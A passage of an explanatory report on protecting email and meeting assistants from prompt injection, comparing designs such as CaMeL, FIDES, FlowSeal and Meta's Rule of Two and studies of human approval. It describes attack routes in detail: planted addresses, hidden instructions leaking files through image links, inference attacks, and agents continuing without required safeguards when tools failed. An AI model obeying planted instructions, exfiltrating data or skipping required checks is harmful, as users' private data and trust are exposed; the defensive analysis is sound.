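Willison allows one exception to this separation. If the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed set of categories, the controller can check that the answer is one of them and pass it on. Priya's assistant could sort her inbox this way. A phishing email might cause the model to choose the wrong folder, but it couldn't add to the actions already available for that folder.

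He called his own proposal "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one programming mistake that lets an email's text reach the privileged model would undo the protection.

### Patterns for an email assistant

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describe six designs, all meant to prevent untrusted text from triggering any harmful action after a model has read it. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable guarantees while it depends on today's language models, so each design limits what an agent can do.

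| Pattern | How it works | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, because the model doesn't read it |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading anything | Change the inputs to those calls, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer about its own document |
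| Dual model | A model without tools reads the text, and a model with tools handles only variable names | Falsify the text stored in a variable |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program before any software opens the data | Change values inside the program |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Little, if it was in the request; the pattern isn't aimed at text in emails |

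For an assistant that handles mail and calendars, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider the dual-model design and the two designs that plan before reading. If Priya asks her assistant to send today's schedule to her boss, the plan has two steps, reading the calendar and sending an email to her boss's address. A stranger's invitation can't add a step or change the recipient, because the steps and the recipient came from Priya's request, but it can change what the email says.

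The paper argues that these restrictions would make an email assistant only slightly less useful, since a stranger's text should rarely decide which actions it takes. But an attacker who can change only the inputs to those actions can still steal data. If Priya asks for a reply to an attacker's email, text planted in that email could influence what the assistant looks up and make it hide the results in the reply using invisible characters. The assistant would still have followed its plan to search and then reply.

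### CaMeL: sending Bob a document

Researchers at Google DeepMind examined this weakness in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), which introduced a system called CaMeL. Willison (2025) describes the paper's example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, in which a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested in their last meeting and adds that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes.

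In the dual-model design, the quarantined model has to find the address, because the privileged model can't read the notes. If someone has planted text in them, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address. The privileged model then sends the document to whatever address the variable contains, so the attacker gets the document without influencing the privileged model.

In CaMeL, the privileged model turns the user's request into a short program, written in a restricted version of the programming language Python. If Bob works for Priya's supplier, a simplified program might look like this:

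```
notes    = find_latest_meeting_notes()
name     = ask_quarantined_model("Which document did Bob request?", notes)
address  = ask_quarantined_model("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
document = fetch_file(name)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=document)
```

The model writes the whole program before any software opens the notes. An interpreter then runs the program line by line. It tags each value with its source and who may read it, and any value derived from another inherits that value's tags. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. Suppose the policy lets the assistant read notes freely but requires approval to send mail to anyone who isn't on Priya's list of trusted contacts.

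| Stage | Honest notes | Notes with a planted address |
|---|---|---|
| Program | The five lines above | The same five lines |
| Document name | Revised drawings, from the notes | Revised drawings, from the notes |
| Address | Bob's, from the notes | The attacker's, from the notes |
| Check before sending | The address is on the list | The address is not on the list |
| Result | Bob gets the drawings | The software stops and asks Priya |

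The address has the same origin in both runs, so the tag can't show whether the address is genuine. It shows only that the address came from an untrusted source and needs checking. Whether it passes that check depends on the contact list. If Bob were a new contact, the honest run would also stop and ask Priya.

An attacker could instead leave the address unchanged and change the document's name, so that the program fetches a memo containing Priya's price limit. A policy that checks only the recipient would let the memo go to Bob. CaMeL can stop this with the tag that records who may read the memo, but only if someone has marked the memo as internal and written a policy that uses the mark.

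CaMeL's most dependable protection is its fixed program. The assistant can take only the actions in a plan made from trusted information, a property that *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls control-flow integrity. Planted text may affect which of two branches in the program runs, but it can't add a branch. Control-flow integrity holds without any policy, but protection for the values inside the program, such as addresses and file names, depends on the policies.

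Someone has to write those policies and keep them up to date, and the DeepMind researchers list this among CaMeL's main limitations. Willison says anything requiring ordinary users to think about security policies makes him nervous. He has worked with application security for two decades and still hasn't fully mastered Amazon's cloud permission system. At Priya's company, an administrator could write most of the rules but wouldn't know that Bob had changed jobs or that a particular memo was sensitive.

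The design can also improve privacy. The privileged model needs to be good at planning, but it sees only Priya's request. The quarantined model has the easier job of picking out facts from her mail, which a small model on her own computer might be able to do. The company that runs the privileged model would then never receive her mail.

### How CaMeL performs in tests

CaMeL's developers say it "effectively solves" the AgentDojo test. Other teams that have run CaMeL agree about its security but found it much less useful than its developers did.

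*SecureClaw* (2026) tested an adapted version of CaMeL on the 629 attack cases and 97 ordinary tasks. No attack succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the ordinary tasks, while the paper's own system, also called SecureClaw, completed 59. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), whose system is different from the similarly named AgentSentry, compared three systems and found that CaMeL blocked the most attacks (99.3%) but was slower and completed fewer tasks.

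CaMeL's policies account for some of the tasks it fails to complete. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks with the policies on and off. With them on, CaMeL completed 37.5% of the tasks. With them off, it completed about twice as many, but some attacks succeeded.

These three papers all propose systems that compete with CaMeL, and a rival's adaptation of CaMeL may not work as well as the original. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) also proposes a competitor, TACIT, but reports that TACIT completes about as many tasks as CaMeL.

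Results with newer models are more encouraging. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL with five models in systems where one agent delegates work to others. On a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, running CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the average drop was 13.4 points. The tests used no data policies, so a company that added them would probably see a larger drop.

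Much of the difficulty arises because CaMeL's privileged model has to write code for tool results it will never see, whereas an ordinary agent can read a search result and then work out how to use it. Peters-Gill's team therefore had to add a description of the format of every tool's output. They consider this a modest job that a company does once for each set of tools.

CaMeL also uses more computing. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested it on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and found that, for the median task, it used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an agent with no defence. This was the largest increase among the defences compared.

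### FIDES: a label on every piece of text

CaMeL's tags are a form of information-flow control, which labels data by origin and sensitivity and checks the labels before each action. Computer scientists have studied it since the 1970s, as *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) notes. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system with explicit rules for how labels combine. Its planning model chooses one action, gets some information about the result, and then chooses the next, rather than writing a whole program in advance.

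A label has two parts. The integrity part is T for trusted data or U for untrusted data. The confidentiality part is the set *S* of people who may read the data. When the assistant produces something from two pieces of data, the labels combine as follows, where ⊔ means "combined with":

(*i*₁, *S*₁) ⊔ (*i*₂, *S*₂) = (*i*₁ ⊔ *i*₂, *S*₁ ∩ *S*₂)

T ⊔ T is T, and any combination that includes U is U. The result is therefore trusted only if both sources are, and only people who may read both sources may read it. FIDES can then check two rules before an action:

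- **Integrity:** the assistant may take a consequential action only if the combined label of the tool call and all its inputs is T.
- **Confidentiality:** the assistant may send data that has readers *S* to a group of recipients *R* only if *R* ⊆ *S*, meaning that every recipient is allowed to read it.

Here is how some of the material available to Priya's assistant might be labelled, counting the sender and recipients of an email as its permitted readers:

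| Item | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Priya's request | T | Anyone |
| Email from her supplier | U | Priya, the supplier |
| Email from the supplier's rival | U | Priya, the rival |
| Transcript of her private talk about the price limit | T | Priya, her colleague |
| Revised drawings | T | Priya, her team, the supplier |

Suppose the rival's email contains an instruction to send him the price limit. A message based on his email and the transcript would have the label (U, {Priya}), since Priya is the only person who may read both. Sending it to the rival would break both rules. The software would block the message without needing to recognise his email as an attack, and would also block it if he had asked politely.

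Now suppose Priya asks the assistant to reply to her supplier and attach the drawings. The supplier's email and the drawings have the combined label (U, {Priya, the supplier}). The confidentiality rule allows the reply, but the integrity rule blocks it because the supplier's email is untrusted. This would happen constantly in a simple assistant that puts every email into the planning model's context, because everything the model did after reading one outside email would count as untrusted.

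FIDES reduces the problem by hiding text in variables, as the dual-model design does, but only when the text would make the context less trusted or more confidential. The planning model can see the trusted parts of an email directly. For example, if mail servers have authenticated the sender's address, the software could label the address T and the body U. A company can also relax the integrity rule for a particular tool. It might require the decision to send and the choice of recipient to be trusted but let the text of the message depend on untrusted material, which would allow Priya's reply to go out.

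These rules depend on correct labels. The transcript in the table is trusted because only Priya and her colleague were speaking. If the supplier had still been on the call, the software would have to label the transcript U, or his words could steer the assistant.

### How FIDES performs in tests

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, mainly with GPT-4o. Without a defence, they counted 152 attacks as genuine successes. FIDES allowed 21 with its policy checks off and none with them on.

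Under AgentDojo's own scoring, three attacks still succeeded against FIDES with the checks on. The researchers inspected such cases by hand and did not count them as successes. In some, the software had blocked the action. In others, the policy allowed the action, or the attack only changed some text without affecting what the agent did or revealing anything confidential. This is a fair test of whether the policy held, but Priya might still consider an attack successful if it changed her text.

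The way labels were assigned in the test also helped FIDES. A type of field, such as the body of an email, was marked as untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo used it, so no attack in the test could arrive through a field that had been mistakenly trusted. A company using FIDES would have to work out for itself which fields a stranger could write in.

The table shows the share of ordinary tasks that GPT-4o completed when there was no attack.

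| Setting | No defence | Policy checks alone | FIDES with policy checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Adding policy checks to an ordinary agent halved its success at office tasks. Hiding untrusted text in variables recovered more than half of that loss. In the travel tasks, the variables only hindered the agent, because the policy allowed most of the necessary actions even after the agent had read untrusted text.

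Some failures came from GPT-4o confusing variable names, and a better model makes fewer such mistakes. With OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, compared with 41% with GPT-4o. Both models are now old, so current ones might do better.

FIDES may use many tokens, however, because its planner has to reread the history at each step. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted both designs to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The CaMeL version used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, and the FIDES version used 29.6 times as many. Mail tasks usually take far fewer steps than tasks done through a screen, so the gap would probably be smaller for Priya.

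### When the next step depends on the email

Both designs work best when Priya's request already determines what the assistant should do. They work less well if she asks the assistant to check her latest emails and add any proposed meeting, because the planning model can't determine whether to create an event without information from the emails.

FIDES can handle this request by restricting the quarantined model's answer. The planning model first asks whether the emails contain a meeting request, and the software accepts only yes or no. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date, time and participants into a variable, and the planning model creates the event without seeing these details. Costa and colleagues include an answer's type in its label, so a policy can accept an untrusted yes or no while rejecting untrusted free text. An attacker can still put a false meeting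 in Priya's calendar, but a yes or no answer cannot carry an instruction to do something else.

They did not use restricted answers in their AgentDojo tests, because most of its tasks didn't need them. By their count, the right actions depended on the content of retrieved data in 5% of the office tasks, 10% of the travel tasks, 42.9% of the Slack tasks and 43.8% of the banking tasks. The low office figure supports Beurer-Kellner's view that mail assistants lose little by planning first.

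AgentDojo's office tasks all start with a request from the user, though, and some assistants also act when new mail arrives. Sorting new mail is manageable because the assistant can choose from a fixed list of folders. A standing request to deal with whatever a supplier needs is much harder, since nobody can list in advance everything the supplier might ask for. Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks have the same problem because they tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. FIDES blocks most of these tasks, as it is designed to, even though the user wanted the agent to follow the instructions.

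### When one agent instructs another

A guarantee for one agent may not hold for several agents working together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a coordinating agent could call on two others, one to search a database and one to send messages. All three ran CaMeL on GPT-5.2, without data policies. The user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants' details on Slack. Someone had planted instructions in the database to send the same details to an outside email address.

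CaMeL kept the planted text away from the privileged models of the first two agents. But the coordinator put the summary, which contained the planted text, into its instructions to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated those instructions as its user's request, so its privileged model read the planted text and wrote a program that also emailed the applicants' details to the outsider.

Priya's company could create the same problem by connecting a mail agent to a separate agent for the task board. The researchers prove that, under mild assumptions about what users can ask for, any such system that reads untrusted data will lack control-flow integrity for some requests, even if every agent has it on its own.

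Multi-CaMeL gives each agent two separate inputs. Instructions go to the privileged model, while anything from a tool goes into variables that the model can't read. The interpreter blocks any instruction that contains text from a tool.

To test it, they divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents and ran 949 attacks on each of five models. GPT-4.1 was the most vulnerable, with attacks succeeding 36.1% of the time without CaMeL, 0.5% with CaMeL in each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. AgentDojo's fixed attacks on GPT-5.5 failed every time even without CaMeL, so for the newest models this benchmark can measure CaMeL's drawbacks but reveals little about how much security it adds.

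### Leaks without planted instructions

FIDES tracks data as it moves, but doesn't stop someone from learning a secret by watching what the assistant chooses to do. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would essentially mean that once the assistant had read something private, it could take no action that outsiders can see.

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) shows how an outsider could exploit an assistant's choices. The outsider shares a page of true and invented private details and asks the assistant to clean it up. The entries that the assistant refuses to delete reveal which details are true. Priya's supplier could try this with a list of possible price limits. In another attack, the outsider asks the assistant to fill in its part of a shared document, which looks like ordinary teamwork. In a third, the request arrives through one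 channel and the assistant discloses the information through another.

None of these attacks needs a planted instruction. In tests on assistants whose prompt contained an elaborate procedure for checking consent, they leaked between 43.8% and 75.6% of the private items, compared with 1.9% to 3.0% for the attacks that the procedure's designers had prepared for. The procedure began when the assistant received a request for information, but the model didn't recognise these attacks as requests.

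Their defence, FlowSeal, labels private records by source, and software outside the model checks every attempt to write or share something. Across the team's tests, agents using FlowSeal leaked between 0% and 3.3% of items and completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best alternative. On an agent connected to live Gmail and Notion accounts, the clean-up attack leaked 34.7% of items with an earlier defence and none with FlowSeal.

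FlowSeal still relies on a separate language model to catch secrets that the assistant has paraphrased. This model compares each proposed message with the protected records. The outsider can't communicate with it directly, but the model can make mistakes. Shim and colleagues also excluded prompt injection from their tests, so FlowSeal's figures can't be compared with those for CaMeL or FIDES.

A different kind of test supports putting the check in software, where the assistant can't skip it. In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) made protective tools such as file scanners fail during a task. Agents carried on without the required protection in 97 runs, but in none of the 576 runs where software enforced the requirement at the moment of action.

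### False text in a permitted answer

Priya's assistant must be able to show her what her emails say, so all of these designs let untrusted text reach her screen. In one of TACIT's tests, a user asked the agent to book a hotel, and the reviews contained a recommendation for a different hotel, planted by an attacker. The agent booked the right hotel but repeated the planted recommendation when it quoted the reviews. AgentDojo counted this as a successful attack. The TACIT paper argues that the protection did not fail, because its policy allows public reviews to reach the user.

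That describes the policy correctly, but a user could still act on the recommendation. A planted email could make the quarantined model return an empty summary or one with a false figure, as in the Outlook test, where a hidden note changed the invoice amount. It could also try to get Priya to do what the assistant can't. Willison's 2023 proposal gives an example in which the quarantined model writes the user's private data as a scrambled block of text and invites the user to paste it into a website.

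FIDES could apply its stricter rule and block any message whose text depends on untrusted data, but it treats answers to the user as harmless. An assistant that couldn't summarise a stranger's email would be little use to Priya. Software that tracks the origin of every sentence could still use the labels to show her which parts of a summary came from outside the company, and she could check those against the original email before paying an invoice.

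## How much do narrower permissions and human approval help?

A company can't add CaMeL or FIDES to an assistant it has already bought. Priya's employer can only change the settings the vendor offers, or choose a product with better ones. Most of these settings either remove an ability from the assistant or make it ask a person before using that ability. Removing an ability works no matter how an attacker words an email, while asking a person works only if she notices that something is wrong.

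### Removing what an attack needs

Security engineers call narrowing permissions "least privilege", which means giving a program only the access its job requires. Logging in to an account rarely achieves this by itself. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing what it is allowed to do there. A token that lets Priya's assistant send her weekly report would also let it send her price limit to a stranger.

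| Measure | Step it blocks | What can still go wrong | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | Sending, deleting, creating events | Images and links in answers leak data; summaries are false | Reasoning |
| Drafts in place of sent mail | Sending without the user | She sends a draft without reading it closely | Reasoning |
| Access for one task at a time | Reaching unrelated mail and files | The attacker takes what the task needs | Reasoning |
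| List of permitted recipients | Sending to a stranger | The attacker controls a listed account, or uses another exit | Tests of larger systems with similar rules, such as FIDES |
| No automatic image loading | Leaking data when the answer appears | Links, web browsing and sent mail still work | Real flaws that used this exit, but no controlled comparison |
| Outgoing network limits | Contacting the attacker's server | A permitted site stores or forwards the data | Stopped all 30 attacks in the eBay test |
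| Separate sessions for outside mail | Bringing planted text and private data together | A false claim passes from one session to the other | Tests of stricter designs, such as CaMeL |
| Logs and undo | Nothing, but they limit the damage | Nobody can recall leaked data | Reasoning |

Read-only access is the strongest of these restrictions if the token itself doesn't permit sending, because the mail provider's server will then reject any request to send. If the token permits sending and the assistant's maker has only left out the send function, the restriction depends on the maker's software. Limits on network traffic also depend on software. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox* describes a way around Microsoft's limits that the company had closed by 19 August 2026.

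Drafts give Priya a chance to catch a bad message, but an attacker can exploit them. In 2026, the Norwegian data scientist Håkon Måløy found that hidden instructions in an outside email could make Outlook's Copilot put internal material into a reply to the attacker, according to iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm*. Priya might read only the first paragraph of a polite reply with a long email history below it, then send it.

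An assistant given access for one task at a time might get a supplier's messages and the current drawings for a single request, then lose access to them when the request is done. Many products instead give the assistant broad, lasting access. Copilot Cowork, a Microsoft agent that sends mail, schedules meetings and edits files, can search nearly everything its user is allowed to open. Administrators can reduce how much it can search. PromptArmor's *Securing Microsoft Copilot Cowork* (2026) recommends excluding sensitive SharePoint sites from Copilot's search, limiting other sites to named groups, and regularly removing old sharing permissions. These changes would also keep Copilot from revealing salary reviews in a forgotten folder when a user asks an innocent question.

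### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a way to choose among these measures. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, for example by deleting an email or booking a room. The rule builds on the lethal trifecta but broadens its third property, so it also covers attacks that destroy data without stealing it. If a job needs all three properties, the agent should not work autonomously. A person has to approve its actions, or the developer has to find another reliable check.

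Meta illustrates the rule with an email assistant, and its three configurations translate easily to Priya's work.

| Version of Priya's assistant | Properties | What it does | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known senders only | B and C | Reads and answers mail from colleagues and listed suppliers | An attacker takes over a supplier's account, or a colleague forwards a stranger's email |
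| Public enquiries | A and C | Answers the company's sales address, without access to her inbox, calendar or files | An attacker makes it send false quotes or phishing emails in the company's name |
| Supervised | A and B | Reads all her mail, but sends only to trusted people or after she checks the draft | An attacker controls a trusted account, or Priya approves a bad message |

The agent's configuration can also change during a session. For example, the agent might look up pump prices on the web, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens any contracts. The web pages could still mislead it, but it could not send the contracts out.

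Meta's diagram of the rule originally labelled each pair of properties "Safe", a stronger claim than the text made, according to Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025). That label is wrong, because an attacker could use the public-enquiries version to deceive customers even though it has no secrets to leak. Meta says the rule addresses only the most serious consequences of prompt injection and doesn't cover false answers or an agent's own mistakes. The known-senders version could still delete Priya's inbox through a misunderstanding, much as OpenClaw did to Summer Yue's.

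Another weakness is that the rule resets with each new session. MemGhost's emails made agents save false notes in one session and act on them in the next. A company that follows the rule would therefore have to treat any saved note based on a stranger's email, or any summary of a call with an outsider, as untrustworthy.

Meta reports no tests of the rule. Its reasoning is sound, because an assistant that cannot communicate cannot send out a secret. But the developer has to know every way the assistant can communicate, and Microsoft more than once missed ways Copilot could send data out. The supervised version comes closest to what Priya wants from an assistant, and it relies on her checking what she approves.

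### How carefully people check

Frequent prompts cause approval fatigue, in which people "stop paying close attention to what they're approving" (Anthropic, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*). The largest set of figures comes from coding agents, which often ask for permission.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes, which suggests they think harder about a whole plan than about a single command.

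Anthropic also paid 1,053 professional testers to work in a test environment without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

Priya might do better than the testers, because they had none of their own files at stake and a wrong email address is easier to recognise than a dangerous command. Anthropic also published these figures to justify replacing prompts with an automated check. Even so, the decline over a session is a good reason not to ask her about dozens of routine actions.

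*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) is a smaller study that included email and calendar tasks. In its opening example, a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Instructions planted in a supplier's note make the agent copy the full invoice rows into the file for the auditor. The agent then asks permission to send the file. Even an attentive person could miss the problem, because the recipient is correct, the filename looks ordinary, and nothing in the request shows that the file contains the full rows.

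The researchers recruited 80 volunteers and had them judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each person used one of four approval screens.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
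| The same information, with a sentence on the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

According to the last screen in the invoice case, the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and was about to send it to the auditor. The screen also showed the user's instruction, so she could compare the two.

Most of the improvement came from showing more information. The added sentence may have helped too, but with only 20 people per screen, the estimated effect ranged from 19.7 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 more. Attacks were also far more common in the study than they would be in Priya's inbox. Someone who approves harmless requests all week will probably be less alert than a volunteer who sees an unsafe one half the time. Even with the best screen, participants approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

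Some people avoid the prompts altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, and user review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed actions to run without approval. In 31, the prompt did not give enough information for an informed decision. (Some reports fall into both groups.)

Having users write rules in advance may work poorly, even though it would seem to reduce this burden. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Yan, 2026) compared three ways for 113 people to supervise a simulated day of an agent's actions: approving each one, leaving the decision to a model, or writing policies about acceptable consequences. The users' own policies blocked the least overreach.

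### Letting a program do the checking

Anthropic's auto mode uses a classifier to decide which actions may proceed. In the experiment with testers, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Testers approved 800 commands that it blocked and rejected only six that it allowed. In a separate exercise, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the classifier, and Anthropic used the results to reduce its miss rate from 12% to 7%. The attacks were artificial, so these rates don't show how often it would miss a real one.

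Auto mode's best test result is only limited evidence that it prevents attacks. The testing company Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to inject instructions into each of three Claude models with auto mode on, and none succeeded. But the average success rate against the latest Claude models was only 0.09% without auto mode or other added safeguards, so there were almost no successful attacks for auto mode's classifier to prevent. The attackers had also developed their texts against an older Claude model and did not adapt them to the models in the test.

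Hossain and colleagues built a different kind of check, a monitor that records which files the agent used to make each new file. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it could block actions, one agent carried out 5.0% of unsafe effects, down from 43.3%. The monitor doesn't rely on the agent's account of its actions, which is useful if planted text has misled the agent.

These results support using a program for the many routine decisions and asking Priya about the few with serious consequences, such as a first message to a new address. But the tests don't show how well she would review those requests. An attacker who can keep trying may also eventually get past a classifier, as Nasr and colleagues found with other filters.

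### When a message to yourself needs no approval

Approval can't help if an exemption lets the assistant act without it. Copilot Cowork normally asks before it sends an email or posts a Teams message. In May 2026, researchers found that it skipped approval when the recipient was its own user, and that users had no setting to change this. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* shows how an attacker could exploit the exemption.

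In the demonstration, the user uploaded a Skill containing planted instructions, then asked Cowork to review the week's work. Cowork collected links that let anyone who had them download the user's files. It then sent the user a Teams message containing external images, with the links embedded in the image addresses. When the user opened the message, Teams requested the images and so sent the links to the attacker, who could download the files. The activity log showed that Cowork had posted a message but did not show the harmful content.

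The exemption considered only the recipient, but the data leaked when the message appeared on screen. It probably seemed sensible because a note to yourself shouldn't reveal anything to anyone else, and asking about each one would add to approval fatigue. A list of permitted recipients would also have failed, since it would include Priya. Blocking outside images in messages written by the agent would have prevented the leak without another prompt.

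The attack worked in all five trials, including with Claude Opus 4.7, one of the models that power Cowork. Five trials are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. The instructions were in a Skill that the user had chosen to install. PromptArmor argues that they could have come from other sources, such as web pages, but it did not test this.

The company treated the problem as a risk in the product's design and published it to warn users. Its report includes no reply from Microsoft. Microsoft's *Application card* for Cowork calls approval the product's "primary safety mechanism" and says it ensures that no irreversible action happens without explicit human consent. Microsoft makes a similar promise about "sensitive actions" on a separate page. That promise holds only if messages to yourself don't count as sensitive, but the demonstration shows that they can be sensitive. Willison (2026)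 cites the case as an example of the biggest challenge in designing agents, which is keeping attackers from getting data out.

Administrators can block downloads from chosen SharePoint sites so the agent can't obtain the links. This also restricts staff considerably, because they can then open the files only in a browser and can't print them or use them in Word or Excel.

Users can also create their own exemptions. Microsoft describes a "Don't ask again" option that skips the prompt for similar actions for the rest of a conversation, and an "Approve All" button for several waiting requests. If Priya chooses "Don't ask again" for a harmless email to a colleague and Cowork later reads a malicious message in the same conversation, it may be able to send out her files without asking. PromptArmor advises companies to prohibit the option for sending, scheduling, and changing or deleting files.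 It lists this as a company policy and gives no administrator setting to enforce it, so companies may have to rely on staff to comply.

### What the vendors switch on

Microsoft 365 Copilot uses classifiers to look for planted instructions and applies other safeguards when it retrieves material, but the classifiers may not be available in every Copilot feature, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Copilot for Word Can Copy Hidden Prompts Into New Documents* (2026). Since July 2026, Microsoft's email security product, Defender for Office 365, has also quarantined messages that it identifies with high confidence as prompt injection. This is on by default, but only for customers with Plan 2 or E5 licences (Microsoft, 2026).

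Some protection depends on an administrator. To fix the Outlook flaws that Måløy reported, customers have to turn on external sender tagging, which marks mail from outside the company. Microsoft's advisory, *CVE-2026-55145 Outlook Copilot Tampering Vulnerability*, explains that the tag lets Microsoft's software isolate untrusted content before passing it to Copilot. The advisory reports no exploitation. A company that overlooks the advisory may assume that Microsoft has fixed everything on its own servers, as it did with EchoLeak.

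A stricter option would keep all outside mail away from the assistant. A 2025 entry in Microsoft's roadmap, reproduced by Ferreira in *Controls for XPIA risk from external emails in Copilot Chat*, describes a policy for excluding external emails from Copilot Chat, with a preview planned for mid-2025. The policy resembles the rule that Reddy and Gujral proposed after EchoLeak and would have the same drawback for Priya, because the assistant couldn't read emails from her supplier, who is an outsider.

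These layers can still fail together. Måløy also reported a flaw in Copilot for Word. Microsoft first blocked his wording and later upgraded the model, but by his account, he got past the upgrade within a day, and the same type of attack still worked when he published on 28 July.

Google protects Gemini with a similar combination of training, filters and approval prompts, but Miggo's calendar attack got past some of these defenses. An approval requirement protects Priya only if the vendor's list of risky operations includes the one the attacker uses.

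Claude used to ask before sending mail by default, but the default has become looser. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. A new user who expects to review each message should therefore check the setting first. The published tests of auto mode cover coding and don't show how well it recognises an email that shouldn't be sent.

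In ChatGPT, the approval setting matters most for tasks that start when new mail arrives. If the user has allowed all actions, such a task may not pause for approval. While the user is asleep, a stranger's email could then both start the task and contain instructions that the assistant follows.

### Limits for meeting assistants

The case for similar limits in meetings rests more on reasoning and past incidents than on experiments. Priya's company can block outside bots by refusing their requests to connect to staff calendars. Hosts can also hold unknown participants in a waiting room and turn away any bot they did not invite. Both measures keep the bot's maker from getting the recording, but neither works against an app such as Granola, which listens on a participant's own computer. When the supplier hosts the call, the supplier decides whom to admit.

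A company can help keep recaps from reaching the wrong people by sending them only to the organiser, who then chooses the recipients. This would probably have kept the investors' private remarks from Bilzerian, if the organiser had checked who was present for which part. Since June 2026, organisers in Teams have been able to share a recording, transcript, summary and notes through a single link, according to ChangePilot, a site that covers changes to Microsoft 365. Attendees can pass on the link, and absent colleagues can request access, which the organiser can refuse. She should check whether a colleague who needs only the summary would also get the full transcript.

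A retention limit can reduce the damage from a later attack. If the company deletes transcripts after 30 days, an attacker who takes control of the assistant in October can't make it search the transcript of a July negotiation. The limit also has to cover the vendor's copies, emailed recaps and the assistant's notes, and the company must suspend it for anything relevant to a lawsuit.

The last precaution is to have someone confirm an action item before the assistant acts on it. The notetaker could list new items as proposals and add each one to the task board only after the person named as its owner accepts it. This would help even without attackers, because notetakers often name the wrong owner. Nobody appears to have tested whether people would review such a list carefully, and after a long meeting they might accept everything. For a payment or a change of bank details, the company could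 require confirmation from the person who supposedly asked for it, by phone or through another channel that the assistant can't write to.

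## Can any rule tell a legitimate request from a planted one?

Phoning someone to confirm a payment is sensible, but Priya can't do it for every email that asks for something. Her supplier wants the latest drawings, a colleague wants a meeting confirmed, and the finance office wants a form. An assistant that ignored every request from someone other than Priya would be little help with this mail.

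Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that most defences mistakenly look for instructions hidden in data, when what matters is whether someone with the right to authorise the request has done so.

Suppose a consultant who visited the pump factory emails Priya to ask for €640 in travel costs and says that her department head has approved the refund. The assistant should pass the request to the finance office if the department head did approve it, but if she didn't, the same email may be attempted fraud. A defence that stops outside text from influencing any action would block the request in both cases. The paper gives CaMeL as an example of such a defence, which is a little unfair, because CaMeL can also stop and ask the user.

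### Five parts of one request

Contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004, holds that a flow of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of its setting. For example, a patient's test results may go to her doctor but not to her employer. Each norm has five parameters, which Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian use to judge actions as well as disclosures.

| Parameter | Question | In the refund email |
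|---|---|---|
| Sender | Who is making the request? | The consultant, or someone using his name |
| Receiver | Who gets the result? | The finance office, and then whoever owns the bank account |
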